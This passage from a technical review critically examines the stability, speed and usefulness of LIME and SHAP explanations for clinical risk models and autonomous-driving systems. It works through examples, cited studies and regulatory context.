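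$$D=\underset{r,s}{\text{mean}}\,\bigl\|\phi_{t+1}^{(r)}-\phi_t^{(s)}\bigr\|^2,\qquad N_t=\underset{r\neq s}{\text{mean}}\,\bigl\|\phi_t^{(r)}-\phi_t^{(s)}\bigr\|^2$$

$D$ contains the sampling error of both moments. Subtracting the average of $N_t$ and $N_{t+1}$ removes it, which leaves an estimate of how far the underlying scores moved:

$$\hat\Delta^2=D-\tfrac12\,(N_t+N_{t+1})$$

We apply this in the table to the risk model that requires both a high heart rate and a high lactate, and to the "either" model, which requires only one of them. Lactate stays at 3, and we assume the mean squared distance between repeated runs is 0.020.

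| Model and heart rate | $D$ | Repeated runs | $\hat\Delta^2$ | Change in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed, 101 to 102 | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Both needed, 102 to 99 | 0.200 | 0.020 | 0.180 | −0.6 |
| Either enough, 99 to 101 | 0.200 | 0.020 | 0.180 | 0 |

The change in the first row is almost entirely sampling error, so taking more samples would reduce it. The other two rows show real changes in the scores, but the prediction changes in only one of them.

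SHAP makes it possible to calculate how much of the change the prediction accounts for. Its scores add up to the prediction minus a fixed baseline, so they must move by at least as much in total as the prediction does. Using scores averaged over the repeated runs, the remainder is

$$R=\sum_i\bigl|\bar\phi_{t+1,i}-\bar\phi_{t,i}\bigr|-\bigl|f(x_{t+1})-f(x_t)\bigr|$$

Between 102 and 99, both scores fall from 0.3 to 0 and the prediction falls by 0.6, so $R$ is zero. In the "either" model, lactate's score falls by 0.3 and heart rate's rises by 0.3 while the prediction stays the same, so $R$ is 0.6. LIME's scores have no fixed total, so $R$ is not meaningful for LIME.

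A large $R$ needs one more check, because the change in the explanation may be correct. In the "either" model, resetting lactate to 1 lowers the risk from 0.7 to 0.1 when the heart rate is 99, but leaves it at 0.7 when the heart rate is 101, so the model does depend less on lactate at the second moment. If the model had responded to such resets in the same way at both moments, the shift in credit would be a fault in the explanation.

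With only a few runs, $\hat\Delta^2$ is noisy and can be negative, so the test is more useful over many pairs of moments, including both stable periods and sudden changes. It is too slow to run live on every prediction, but a developer can run it on stored data before the system goes into use.

### Why smoothing can delay a warning

The easiest way to make successive explanations look consistent is to average them over time. A common method mixes each new explanation with the previous average:

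$$s_t=\alpha\,\phi_t+(1-\alpha)\,s_{t-1}$$

A smaller $\alpha$ gives smoother scores that react more slowly. Suppose a patient's heart rate rises from 99 to 101 and stays there, while lactate remains at 3. The original risk model immediately raises its prediction from 0.1 to 0.7, and each feature's SHAP score jumps from 0 to 0.3. With $\alpha=0.2$, the displayed score for each feature is 0.06 at the first high reading, then 0.11, 0.15 and 0.18. At that first reading, the two displayed scores add up to only 0.12 of the 0.6 rise in predicted risk.

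The delay depends on how often the scores are updated. The table shows how long a smoothed score takes after the first high reading to pass half of its new value.

| $\alpha$ | Reading every five minutes | 30 camera frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15 minutes | 0.10 seconds |
| 0.05 | 65 minutes | 0.43 seconds |

A car moving at 50 kilometres per hour travels about six metres in 0.43 seconds. If a pedestrian steps into the road, a smoothed heat map may still highlight the car ahead. Smoothing can also hide brief events almost completely. When $\alpha$ is 0.2, a score of 0.3 that lasts for one reading never rises above 0.06 on the display.

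A feature's smoothed score also takes time to drop after the feature stops affecting the prediction. Suppose another feature's raw score falls from 0.2 to 0 just as the raw heart-rate score rises from 0 to 0.3. With $\alpha=0.2$, the other feature's smoothed score is still higher than heart rate's at the next two readings.

Smoothing a model's explanations would delay them, and the model itself may already react slowly. Albouq and Aslam's network underestimated the peaks by two to three points in the most volatile patient they plotted.

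A centred average uses readings from before and after each moment, so it has no such lag, but it can only be calculated afterwards. It can also make a system look better than it was by spreading high scores back to before the event. A smooth mask fitted to a patient's whole stay could do the same, so high scores just before a failure don't prove that the explanation would have shown a warning at the time.

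Using more samples, if there is time, reduces the noise without adding this lag. Otherwise, the display could smooth only changes small enough to be sampling error. If each score has a standard error of 0.02, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 0.03. The software could average the scores while each new one is within 0.06 of the average, and switch to the new score immediately when it is not. The jump to 0.3 would then appear without delay. Comparing each score with the average, not just with the previous score, also catches a slow deterioration whose individual steps are too small to notice.

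Switching only when the prediction changes would be less safe, because it would miss changes like those in the "either" model.

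## The evidence from medical diagnosis and patient monitoring

Medical researchers often use LIME and SHAP but rarely measure how stable the explanations are. A typical study explains each prediction once and checks whether the top features make medical sense. That check reveals little about stability, because different lists of features can all look sensible. In the S-LIME experiment, LIME's list for the same breast cancer case changed from run to run.

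### Stored patient records

The most favourable results come from models built from decision trees, which TreeSHAP can explain without sampling error. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, single out a 2024 model by Li and colleagues that predicts lung complications after surgery. It was built with XGBoost, using data on 10,284 patients aged 65 or older. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.88 in both the validation data and a prospective group of patients. The figure for an established risk score was about 0.5, which is no better than chance.

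Among the factors an anaesthetist can change, the three that SHAP ranked highest were lung compliance (how easily the lungs stretch), the ventilator's mechanical power and the driving pressure of each breath. Wang and colleagues find this encouraging because nobody had built knowledge of how ventilators injure lungs into the model. But the three measures overlap heavily. For a breath of a given volume, driving pressure rises as compliance falls, so SHAP could divide importance among the measures differently for two models trained on slightly different patients. The review lists the lack of data on SHAP's stability across hospitals as the key barrier to using such models.

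Even an exact explanation has limited use if the prediction is poor. The same review describes a model by Katsin and colleagues, based on 20,309 patients, that predicts low blood pressure after the start of anaesthesia. SHAP's top features included blood pressure beforehand, the dose of the anaesthetic propofol and the use of beta-blockers. But the area under the curve was only 0.73, which means that, given one patient whose pressure dropped and one whose pressure did not, the model would rate the wrong patient as higher risk 27% of the time. SHAP's ranking also doesn't show that raising a patient's blood pressure before surgery would prevent the drop.

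Accurate models can have conflicting explanations. Stenwig and colleagues compared models that predict death in intensive care in a 2022 study cited by Wang and colleagues. The effects of individual features differed considerably between models and in several cases contradicted medical theory. If a hospital replaced one such model with another that was just as accurate, its doctors could see different explanations for the same patients, even if TreeSHAP explained both models.

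*Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis* (Yilmaz Başer, Evran and Cifci, 2025) used stored records and a prototype display, although its subtitle describes the prediction as "real-time". The model combines a random forest and XGBoost to predict whether a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, will die in hospital. The main dataset has 1,000 patients, of whom 300 died, but the paper elsewhere describes the training data as 45,000 patient encounters.

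Yilmaz Başer and colleagues assume stability instead of measuring it. They suggest that SHAP's scores become more stable when every input has a mean of zero and the same variance. Rescaling an input doesn't change how a decision tree can divide the patients, so it should not affect the random forest or XGBoost.

One example shows why a short list of scores can mislead. The model gave a patient a 0.42 risk of death. The explanation lists a normal albumin level (−0.19), a low ratio of two infection markers (−0.14) and a score for signs of sepsis (+0.08), which add up to −0.25. If the baseline is the group's death rate of 0.30, all the scores must add up to +0.12, so the unlisted features together must have raised the risk by 0.37, more than any listed feature changed it. Even with a baseline of 0.50, they would have raised it by 0.17. A doctor who saw only the three listed scores would see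 mainly what lowered the risk and miss most of what raised it.

The strength of an explanation also did not indicate whether the prediction was right. The model missed 56 of the 300 deaths, and its features contributed only weakly in those cases. It also wrongly predicted death for 42 survivors, often with strong contributions from inflammatory markers. A doctor who trusted strong explanations more than weak ones would therefore have trusted many of the false alarms.

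Explanations are more clearly useful when developers use them to look for faults in a model. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes an intensive-care model in which a priest's visit was a strong predictor of death. A visit probably means that staff or relatives already expect the patient to die, so the predictions could go wrong if visiting habits changed. Developers can find such a fault by looking for a pattern across many patients, so the stability of any single explanation matters much less.

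### Heart signals and medical images

*Explainable Federated Learning for Multi-Class Heart Disease Diagnosis via ECG Fiducial Features* (2025) applied SHAP and LIME to a recurrent network that classifies electrocardiograms as arrhythmia, ischaemia (a poor blood supply to the heart muscle) or healthy. The network used nine measurements of each heartbeat and was 92% accurate. SHAP attributed its predictions mostly to the heights of the P wave and the R wave, two of the peaks in a heartbeat. LIME also ranked these heights highly in its examples of arrhythmia and ischaemia.

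This apparent agreement may simply reflect where the recordings came from. The arrhythmia recordings came from one database, the ischaemia recordings from a second and the healthy ones from a third. Wave heights depend on the equipment and electrode placement as well as the heart, so the network may have partly learned to recognise the database. If so, the high SHAP and LIME rankings for wave heights would accurately describe the network, but a cardiologist who found them plausible would miss the problem.

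The paper illustrates LIME with one recording per class and reports no repeated runs. Its argument for real-time use relies on prediction times of under 10 milliseconds on a T4 graphics processor and under 100 milliseconds on an ordinary workstation. These times don't include LIME or SHAP, which would each query the network many times, and the paper doesn't report how long either takes.

The review *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease* (Ganeshan and Magesh, 2026) gives stability figures for both methods, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for SHAP and 0.76 for LIME, but these figures are not usable. Elsewhere it gives SHAP's correlation as 61, although a correlation can't exceed 1, and it prints the variances of the two methods' rankings as 20.09 and 20.18, which look like typesetting errors. The review seems to describe the electrocardiogram study above, since the type of model, the three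 datasets and the accuracy all match. But it lists creatinine, ejection fraction and age as that model's top predictors, none of which is among the study's nine inputs. The study's results also contain no test that could have produced the stability figures.

For images, there is better evidence that LIME's explanations vary. In the MindfulLIME study, they remained unstable on chest X-rays even with 4,000 samples. Ganeshan and Magesh report that in 5 of 28 studies, heat maps from other methods highlighted areas unrelated to disease, such as motion blur or patterns produced by the scanner. That count may be as unreliable as their review's other figures, but the problem is plausible because a network trained on too few scanners can learn such patterns. Wang and colleagues warn that even a heat map that highlights sensible anatomy may not accurately represent how the network reached its prediction.

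### Systems running in hospitals

One of the most fully documented deployments is a sepsis warning system at five New Jersey hospitals. Mahyoub, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of a machine learning model integrated with the clinical workflow*, trained an XGBoost model on 17,750 hospital stays and connected it to Epic, a widely used electronic health record system. The model scores patients every hour, and the system alerts staff to those at high risk. In a three-week evaluation with 1,896 patients, it detected 91% of the 98 sepsis cases. It wrongly flagged 6% of the patients without sepsis, compared with a false positive rate of 30% for the hospitals' existing commercial model.

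False alarms still outnumbered correct ones because sepsis was rare. The published rates imply that about 89 patients were flagged correctly and 108 wrongly. If the model explained every alert, more than half of the flagged patients would have an explanation for a false alarm. Mahyoub and colleagues caution that staff saw the hourly alerts and may have changed their treatment in response, which could have made the model look more accurate than it was.

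An hour is more than enough time for TreeSHAP, which took 3.3 milliseconds to explain a prediction from a 300-tree XGBoost model in Tolay's test. But Mahyoub and colleagues' published SHAP results only rank features across the whole dataset, with lactate first. They did not measure how stable the explanations were for individual patients.

How this model summarises measurements would also affect its explanations. It uses the average of each vital sign over the last six hours and the average of each laboratory value since admission. If a patient's first three lactate results are 1 and the fourth is 4, the average is only 1.75. SHAP could therefore give lactate a low score just after an alarming result, and the explanation would still be faithful to the model. Averages also change slowly from hour to hour, so successive explanations might look consistent partly because the model is slow to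 react.

A second sepsis system, SEPRES, ran in an intensive-care unit at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai from February to June 2021. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Transferability and interpretability of the sepsis prediction models in the intensive care unit*, call it a real-time system. A bedside hub passes on live readings from monitors and ventilators in less than 10 seconds, but that figure doesn't include the time needed to compute a prediction or a SHAP explanation. The model uses hourly summaries of the readings.

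In 67 patients, SEPRES predicted sepsis one to five hours ahead with an area under the curve of 0.86 to 0.90. At the warning threshold, 22 warnings were correct and 17 were false. The published counts of correct and incorrect predictions total 74, more than the 67 patients, so the exact error rates are uncertain.

SEPRES averages the outputs of a tree-based model and a neural network. TreeSHAP can compute Shapley values for the tree-based model, but the neural network needs another method. If both sets of values are computed with the same background data, their average gives the Shapley values of the combined model. A doctor who saw only the tree-based model's values would get an incomplete explanation, even if those values were exact.

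SHAP ranked antibiotic use among the most important features. Chen and colleagues see this as a reason to examine how doctors use antibiotics more closely, but they also note that antibiotics are related to the definition of sepsis used to label the training data. Doctors usually give antibiotics because they already suspect an infection. A doctor may therefore learn little more from a high score for antibiotics than that she or a colleague had already suspected one.

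*Explainable machine-learning predictions for the prevention of hypoxaemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known favourable result from surgery. Their system predicts low blood oxygen and lists the factors that raise or lower the risk. They trained it on minute-by-minute data from more than 50,000 operations and tested it with anaesthetists who reviewed recorded cases. They estimated that anaesthetists who would otherwise anticipate 15% of episodes could anticipate 30% with the system's help. The anaesthetists saw the predicted risk and the explanation together, so it is unclear how much the explanation contributed.

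The table compares four of these studies. None of the time figures measures how long it takes to explain a prediction, and none of the studies reports repeated explanations of the same patient.

| Study | Data | What "real time" or the time figure describes | Published explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yilmaz Başer and colleagues | Stored records | The intended use | SHAP, overall and for individual patients |
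| *Explainable Federated Learning* | Stored recordings | Predictions in under 10 ms | SHAP overall, LIME for three recordings |
| Mahyoub and colleagues | Live, five hospitals | One round of predictions per hour | SHAP overall |
| Chen and colleagues (SEPRES) | Live, one intensive-care unit | Bedside data within 10 seconds | SHAP overall |

Such deployments are still unusual in anaesthesia. Wang and colleagues rated clinical integration in ten areas, from blood pressure during surgery to sedation in intensive care. They rated it low or very low in nine and moderate in the tenth, ultrasound guidance for regional anaesthesia.

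Unstable explanations are not necessarily the reason. The review also cites alerts that don't fit into doctors' work and a lack of evidence that patients benefit. It notes that anaesthetists already rely on the Bispectral Index, a measure of the depth of anaesthesia whose algorithm is secret, because trials and experience have persuaded them that it works.

Wang and colleagues consider LIME poorly suited to high-stakes decisions because different random seeds can change its explanation of the same input. This general criticism isn't based on repeated runs on anaesthesia data. They would like researchers to report how well SHAP's rankings agree after small changes to the input, but nobody has established how much agreement is enough for anaesthesia.

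### Agreement between groups of patients

In one 2026 comparison of two patient cohorts, the SHAP feature rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.865. This suggests that the same features mattered most in both groups overall, which is useful to know before moving a model to another hospital, but it doesn't show that an individual patient's explanation is stable.

The difference comes from averaging. In the earlier example of two features with true scores of 0.10 and 0.09, about 36% of runs had the wrong order. Suppose these are the true scores of heart rate and lactate for every patient, and the errors are independent. Averaging over 1,000 patients then reduces the standard error of the difference between the two scores from 0.028 to 0.0009. Heart rate would come first in practically every group of that size, so two hospitals would agree on the overall ranking even though many of their patients'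 explanations would wrongly rank lactate first.

A correlation of 0.865 also leaves room for noticeable changes in the overall ranking. With ten features, the top feature could fall to fifth place while the next four each moved up by one, and the correlation would still be

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\,(4^2+4\cdot1^2)}{10\,(10^2-1)}\approx 0.88$$

However, disagreement between hospitals may reflect differences in their patients or background data rather than a fault. Testing individual explanations would require repeated runs on the same patients, and the results should include the worst cases as well as the average.

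### Do explanations help doctors catch wrong advice?

Even a stable and faithful explanation may not help a doctor notice that a model is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with image-based explanations, not with LIME or SHAP scores. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, the study randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without. The participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each reviewed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

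The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI. The table shows how it changed with predictions from a standard model and from one the researchers had deliberately biased.

| Predictions shown | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased model | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

The explanations offset only a small part of the harm done by the biased model, and that improvement was not statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues used written cases, so doctors might behave differently with a real patient. They might be more careful, or have less time to study a heat map.

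*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* studied doctors in more realistic conditions. Nineteen intensive-care doctors treated simulated sepsis patients in a room with a mannequin and a researcher who played the nurse. They prescribed fluids and drugs to support blood pressure, and could change their prescription after seeing an AI recommendation, which was sometimes unsafe. The doctors looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they didn't look noticeably more at any of the four types of explanation when the advice was unsafe. The doctors who rated the explanations as useful were not the ones who looked at them most, so surveys of doctors' opinions may be a poor guide to what they do.

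Explanations may also add little when the AI is helpful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when they also saw heat maps of the areas that influenced the predictions. The gain from the heat maps was not statistically significant and amounted to only about seven of the 875 readings. The surgeons went through the three conditions in the same order, so this gain could come from looking at the scan again.

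The review rated eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight tested LIME with 118 participants who were not medical experts. They understood and trusted LIME's explanations significantly less than counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the prediction to change. The result may not apply to doctors, and greater trust would be a drawback if the prediction was wrong.

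Some favourable results provide little evidence about whether explanations help clinicians catch a model's mistakes. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, every recommendation was correct, so anything that persuaded clinicians to accept the advice would improve their accuracy, including an explanation with no connection to the model.

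A better test is to keep the advice the same and change only the explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports a similar test in ten cases, in which researchers made faulty explanations of an insulin dose by shuffling the features and their contributions, without telling the physicians. If physicians make the same decisions with shuffled scores as with the original ones, they are probably not using the content of the explanation. Ten cases are enough to detect only a large effect.

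The same design could show how much instability matters in practice. Researchers could run LIME several times on each patient and show different doctors the results of different runs. If the doctors' decisions varied with the run, the instability would be a risk to patients. If they didn't, the doctors might be ignoring the explanation, or the differences might be too small to affect treatment.

No such experiment can replace a trial with real patients. Wang and colleagues found no prospective trial in anaesthesia that compared AI predictions with and without explanations. They propose comparing both with standard care, using outcomes such as the number of patients with low blood pressure and the length of hospital stays.

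### Independent review under US rules

US law treats a doctor's ability to check a recommendation as a reason for lighter regulation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from being classed as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images or signals from monitoring devices doesn't qualify for the exemption. In 2022, guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, also excluded software for time-critical decisions.

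A list of SHAP scores might help a doctor review an hourly risk score, particularly if the software also shows the measurements behind it. During an emergency, even if the software produces the list within milliseconds, she may not have time to compare it with the patient's record. The time budget therefore has to include reading and checking the explanation.

Software that counts as a medical device doesn't have to use LIME or SHAP. According to Wang and colleagues, the FDA's framework for such software requires transparent and auditable performance but doesn't prescribe a format for explanations. They add that the European Union's AI Act classifies AI for clinical decision support as high-risk and requires documentation and human oversight, but not scores for individual patients. Neither framework sets a minimum level of stability for explanations in anaesthesia.

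### Models that doctors can read directly

Some models don't need a separate explanation method because their predictions are already sums of separate contributions. In an additive model, the output is

$$f(x)=\beta_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i)$$

where $\beta_0$ is a constant and each $f_i$ is a curve or table for one feature. Logistic regression is the simplest case, with straight lines that add up to the log-odds of the risk. A doctor can look up the contribution of each feature, and it will be the same every time. There are no perturbed samples or coalitions, and calculating the contributions takes no longer than making the prediction.

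Wang and colleagues estimate that simple models may discriminate 5–10% less well than complex ones, but they also cite several recent anaesthesia studies in which logistic regression with a Lasso penalty came close to complex models or matched them. A hospital can measure the difference on its own data before deciding whether it justifies using a black-box model.

A purely additive model can't reproduce the risk model from the worked example. The best additive fit, with all four combinations weighted equally, gives the patient a risk of 0.55 instead of 0.7, and a patient with only a high lactate a risk of 0.25 instead of 0.1.

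Adding a term for the pair of features solves this problem:

$$f(x)=0.1+0.6\cdot[\text{heart rate}>100\text{ and lactate}>2]$$

The bracket is 1 if both conditions are true and 0 otherwise. The display can now attribute the extra 0.6 to the combination, whereas SHAP splits it into 0.3 for each feature. A doctor can see that the whole 0.6 would disappear if either value returned to normal. This only works for a small number of interactions, because 20 features have 190 possible pairs.

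Models of this kind still have some of the other problems. The pair's contribution jumps at the threshold, as the prediction does. If two features carry almost the same information, such as systolic and mean blood pressure, retraining on new patients can shift credit from one to the other.

Wang and colleagues also describe a compromise in which a complex model makes the prediction and the doctor sees a logistic regression that approximates it. The regression is easy to read and perfectly repeatable, but it is a surrogate, like the models LIME fits. For patients whose risk depends on an interaction that the regression leaves out, it can give a stable explanation of a prediction that the complex model never made.

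## The evidence from driving

Research on explanations for driving covers four tasks: detecting false messages from other vehicles, recognising objects, predicting how vehicles will move, and choosing an action such as braking. The explanations are for different users, who have very different amounts of time to use them.

| Task | Question for the explanation | Likely users | When they need it |
|---|---|---|---|
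| Detecting false messages | Why did the system flag this car's message? | Security engineers, investigators | Minutes to months later |
| Recognising objects | Which part of the image looked like a pedestrian to the network? | Engineers, investigators | After a test drive or a crash |
| Predicting motion | Why does the model expect that car to pull in? | Engineers | During development |
| Choosing actions | Why did the car brake? | Safety drivers, passengers, investigators | Within seconds, or months later |

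A safety driver sits in a test vehicle, ready to take control. The most detailed stability measurements come from the first task, which involves no steering or braking.

### Detecting false messages

Connected cars broadcast their position and speed to each other, and an attacker can broadcast false values. Nazat, Arreche and Abdallah (2024), in *On Evaluating Black-Box Explainable AI Methods for Enhancing Anomaly Detection*, tested LIME and SHAP on models that detect such attacks, using two datasets. VeReMi contains 993,834 simulated messages, each with six features that give a vehicle's position and speed in three dimensions. The Sensor dataset has 10,000 cases with ten features, such as lane alignment, the time gap to the vehicle ahead and how often messages arrive.

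They trained six types of model on each dataset and ran each explanation method three times. The table shows how much the lists of top features (three for VeReMi, five for Sensor) overlapped when a method explained the same case repeatedly.

| Model | SHAP, VeReMi | LIME, VeReMi | SHAP, Sensor | LIME, Sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Random forest | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
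| Neural network | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Support vector machine | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| AdaBoost | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Nazat and colleagues conclude that SHAP is more stable. Its average was higher on both datasets, at 0.84 against 0.73 for VeReMi and 0.80 against 0.57 for Sensor. But each figure comes from one case, and random lists would also overlap. Their formula compares two runs, although they made three, so it is unclear whether the figures show the overlap of two lists or of all three. For random lists of five features out of ten, the expected overlaps are

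$$\text{two runs: }\frac{1}{5}\cdot 10\cdot\Bigl(\frac{5}{10}\Bigr)^2=0.5,\qquad \text{three runs: }\frac{1}{5}\cdot 10\cdot\Bigl(\frac{5}{10}\Bigr)^3=0.25$$

The values for three features out of six are the same. If the figures compare two runs, SHAP's 0.4 for the decision tree and the forest is below chance, and random lists would match or exceed LIME's 0.6 half the time. If they compare all three runs, only LIME's 0.2 is below chance, but random lists would reach 0.4 or more 36% of the time.

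The overlap needed to show stability may be even higher for VeReMi. Height and vertical speed are probably of little use for describing a car on a road, which leaves four useful features. Any two lists of three features drawn from those four share at least two, so the overlap between two runs would never fall below 0.67.

SHAP's low scores for the decision tree and the forest are surprising, because TreeSHAP gives identical explanations when the model and background data stay the same. Even KernelSHAP could have avoided sampling variation by evaluating all 1,024 coalitions of the ten features. The variation may therefore come from new background data or retrained models.

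Nazat and colleagues also compared rankings averaged over many cases, which should contain little sampling error. On VeReMi, the averaged rankings varied more than the rankings for one case, with an average overlap of 0.67 for SHAP and 0.56 for LIME. Something other than sampling error therefore probably changed between runs.

Perfect overlap can also be meaningless. On VeReMi with rescaled features, the support vector machine had a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 1.00. About 67% of the messages are normal, so a model that called every message normal would get the same figures. Its accuracy also stayed the same when Nazat and colleagues removed the four features that SHAP ranked highest. SHAP gives every feature a score of zero if the output never changes, and software may list tied features in the same order every time. That could explain SHAP's overlap of 1.00 for this model.

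The tests of faithfulness are more informative for the random forest, which had an accuracy of about 0.80 on VeReMi. Removing SHAP's top four features lowered this to 0.68, while removing LIME's top four lowered it only to 0.75, so SHAP's top features were more useful to the model. Another test changed the values of up to five top features and counted how often the predicted class changed. The class changed in 80–90% of VeReMi cases, but there were only six features, so changing five would leave just one unchanged even if they were ranked at random.

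The study's "robustness" test uses models built to mislead the explanation methods, so it does not measure input robustness.

In SHAP's overall rankings, the vehicle's position along one axis of the map was the most important feature for five of the six models on VeReMi. An engineer should check this, because the models may have learned where attackers happened to drive in the simulation, which would not help on other roads.

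### Why SHAP's running time kept growing

Nazat and colleagues published running times in minutes for whole batches of cases. The table shows these times converted to seconds per explanation for the random forest, on a version of the VeReMi task that distinguishes between types of attack.

| Cases explained | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 3.98 | 0.20 |
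| 50,000 | 22.5 | 0.16 |

The last SHAP run took 13 days. SHAP's time per explanation rose a hundredfold when the number of cases did, although it should have stayed roughly constant, as LIME's did from 1,000 cases upwards.

A growing background set would explain this, because KernelSHAP's running time is proportional to the size of that set. Six features form 62 coalitions, excluding the empty and full ones. If Nazat and colleagues used the cases being explained as the background data, each explanation took 31,000 queries (62 coalitions times 500 cases) in the smallest run and 3.1 million in the largest. Dividing by the measured times gives about 138,000 queries per second in both of those runs and about 150,000 in the two intermediate runs.

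Other models follow the same pattern. As the number of cases rose from 500 to 50,000, the time per explanation grew 82-fold for the decision tree, 108-fold for AdaBoost and 110-fold for nearest neighbours. Nazat and colleagues do not state the size of the background set, so this is an inference, but it fits the figures closely.

Three of the published times for the Sensor data look wrong. For the random forest, SHAP reportedly took 0.67 minutes to explain 500 cases and 143 minutes to explain 1,000. When the background set grows with the number of cases, doubling the cases should roughly quadruple the total time, so 500 cases should take about 36 minutes. If the 0.67 is in hours, it equals 40 minutes, which is close to that estimate. The decision tree and AdaBoost figures for 500 cases also fit much better as hours.

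The study's conclusion that LIME is faster therefore depends on how it set up SHAP. With a fixed background of 100 messages, SHAP would need 6,200 queries per explanation for the VeReMi forest. At the same speed, that would take about 0.05 seconds, compared with 0.16 seconds for LIME. SHAP would then meet a deadline of 0.1 seconds, the interval between messages from a car that sends ten per second, but LIME would not. An investigator reviewing a few flagged messages the next day could use either method.

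### A hybrid of LIME and SHAP for road images

Tahir, Alayed and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Hybrid XAI Solution for Autonomous Vehicles*, propose combining the two methods to save time. LIME first scores every feature. SHAP then scores only the $k$ features that LIME ranked highest, and the method mixes the two scores:

$$\phi_i^{\text{hybrid}}=\alpha\,\phi_i^{\text{LIME}}+(1-\alpha)\,\phi_i^{\text{SHAP}}$$

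The other features keep their LIME scores, which creates a new source of instability at the top-$k$ cutoff. Suppose two features have LIME scores of 0.10 and 0.09, both have a SHAP score of 0.30, and only one place is left in the top $k$. With $\alpha=0.5$, the first feature ends up with 0.20 and the second with 0.09, so the difference between them grows from 0.01 to 0.11. If sampling error reverses the two LIME scores in the next run, the final scores are reversed too.

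The hybrid also misses any feature that LIME ranked too low, because it applies SHAP only to the features LIME ranked highest. The final scores no longer add up to the prediction, so users can't use the sum to check them.

Tahir and colleagues tested the method with three image networks on KITTI, a dataset of road scenes. They used a Jetson Nano, a small computer suited to onboard use, and describe the resulting times as optimal for use in a vehicle. The table shows how far a car travels in those times at 30 metres per second, or 108 kilometres per hour.

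| Network | Reported time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.28 s | 8.4 m |
| ResNet-50 | 0.571 s | 17 m |
| SegNet | 3.889 s | 117 m |

The SegNet explanation takes about four seconds, so a safety driver would receive it after the car had passed whatever it described. By then, a camera recording 30 frames per second would have captured another 117 frames. An engineer reviewing a recording could easily wait that long.

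The reported times may not include generating the explanations. The study defines inference time as the sum of preprocessing, running the network and postprocessing, with no term for LIME or SHAP. It also reports that all three networks were faster with explanations than without. ResNet-18, for example, took 0.28 seconds with the hybrid and 0.34 without. Explanations add hundreds of queries to the same network, which cannot make it faster. If one query took 0.28 seconds, 100 queries run one after another would take 28 seconds, in which the car would travel 840 metres.

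Tahir and colleagues report consistency above 70%. They say the score measures how stable explanations are across different images or test cases, but give no formula. Explanations of different images should often differ, because one may show a cyclist and another an empty road. The score therefore can't be read as repeat stability, input robustness or temporal consistency.

The study also reports that the hybrid improved detection. An explanation calculated after a prediction can't change that prediction, so something else must have caused the improvement. The choice of baseline may help explain it. *XAI autonomes Fahren*, a set of slides from Saarland University, lists the results of OD-XAI, an earlier system that used the same three types of network.

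| Network | Baseline in the hybrid study | With the hybrid | OD-XAI, training data | OD-XAI, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.9761 | 0.9780 | 0.9761 | 0.9786 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.9281 | 0.9300 | 0.9281 | 0.9318 |
| SegNet | 0.9655 | 0.9680 | 0.9655 | 0.9630 |

The baseline accuracies match OD-XAI's training accuracies to four decimal places, so Tahir and colleagues probably took them from that earlier work instead of running their own networks without explanations. Two of the three improvements disappear if OD-XAI's test accuracies are used as the baseline.

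The design does let explanations affect the car's behaviour in one way, by adding the hybrid scores to the rule that chooses the next action. This could make driving less safe, because any sampling error in the explanation would affect the decision. Suppose braking scores 0.02 higher than the next best action, and the added term has a standard error of 0.02. If the error is normally distributed, it would reverse the choice in about 16% of runs.

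Grad-CAM, which uses heat maps to explain a system's decisions about road images, has problems too. *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that these maps sometimes highlighted road edges that the driving system never used, and warns that they can give users a false sense of security.

### Predicting motion during a merge

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *On Trustworthy Decision-Making Process of Human Drivers*, used SHAP to study how drivers join a busy motorway. They extracted 796 merges from recordings of real traffic in China and trained a recurrent network to predict how far the merging car was from the end of the ramp. The network's six inputs were the car's forward and sideways speeds, and its distance and speed difference from the vehicles ahead and behind.

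At the start of a merge, SHAP ranked the car's own two speeds highest. By the middle, the speed difference to the vehicle ahead also ranked near the top. Across all merges, the distribution of SHAP scores changed most from one moment to the next at the beginning and settled towards the end. The scores at one moment also predicted those at the next better as the merge went on.

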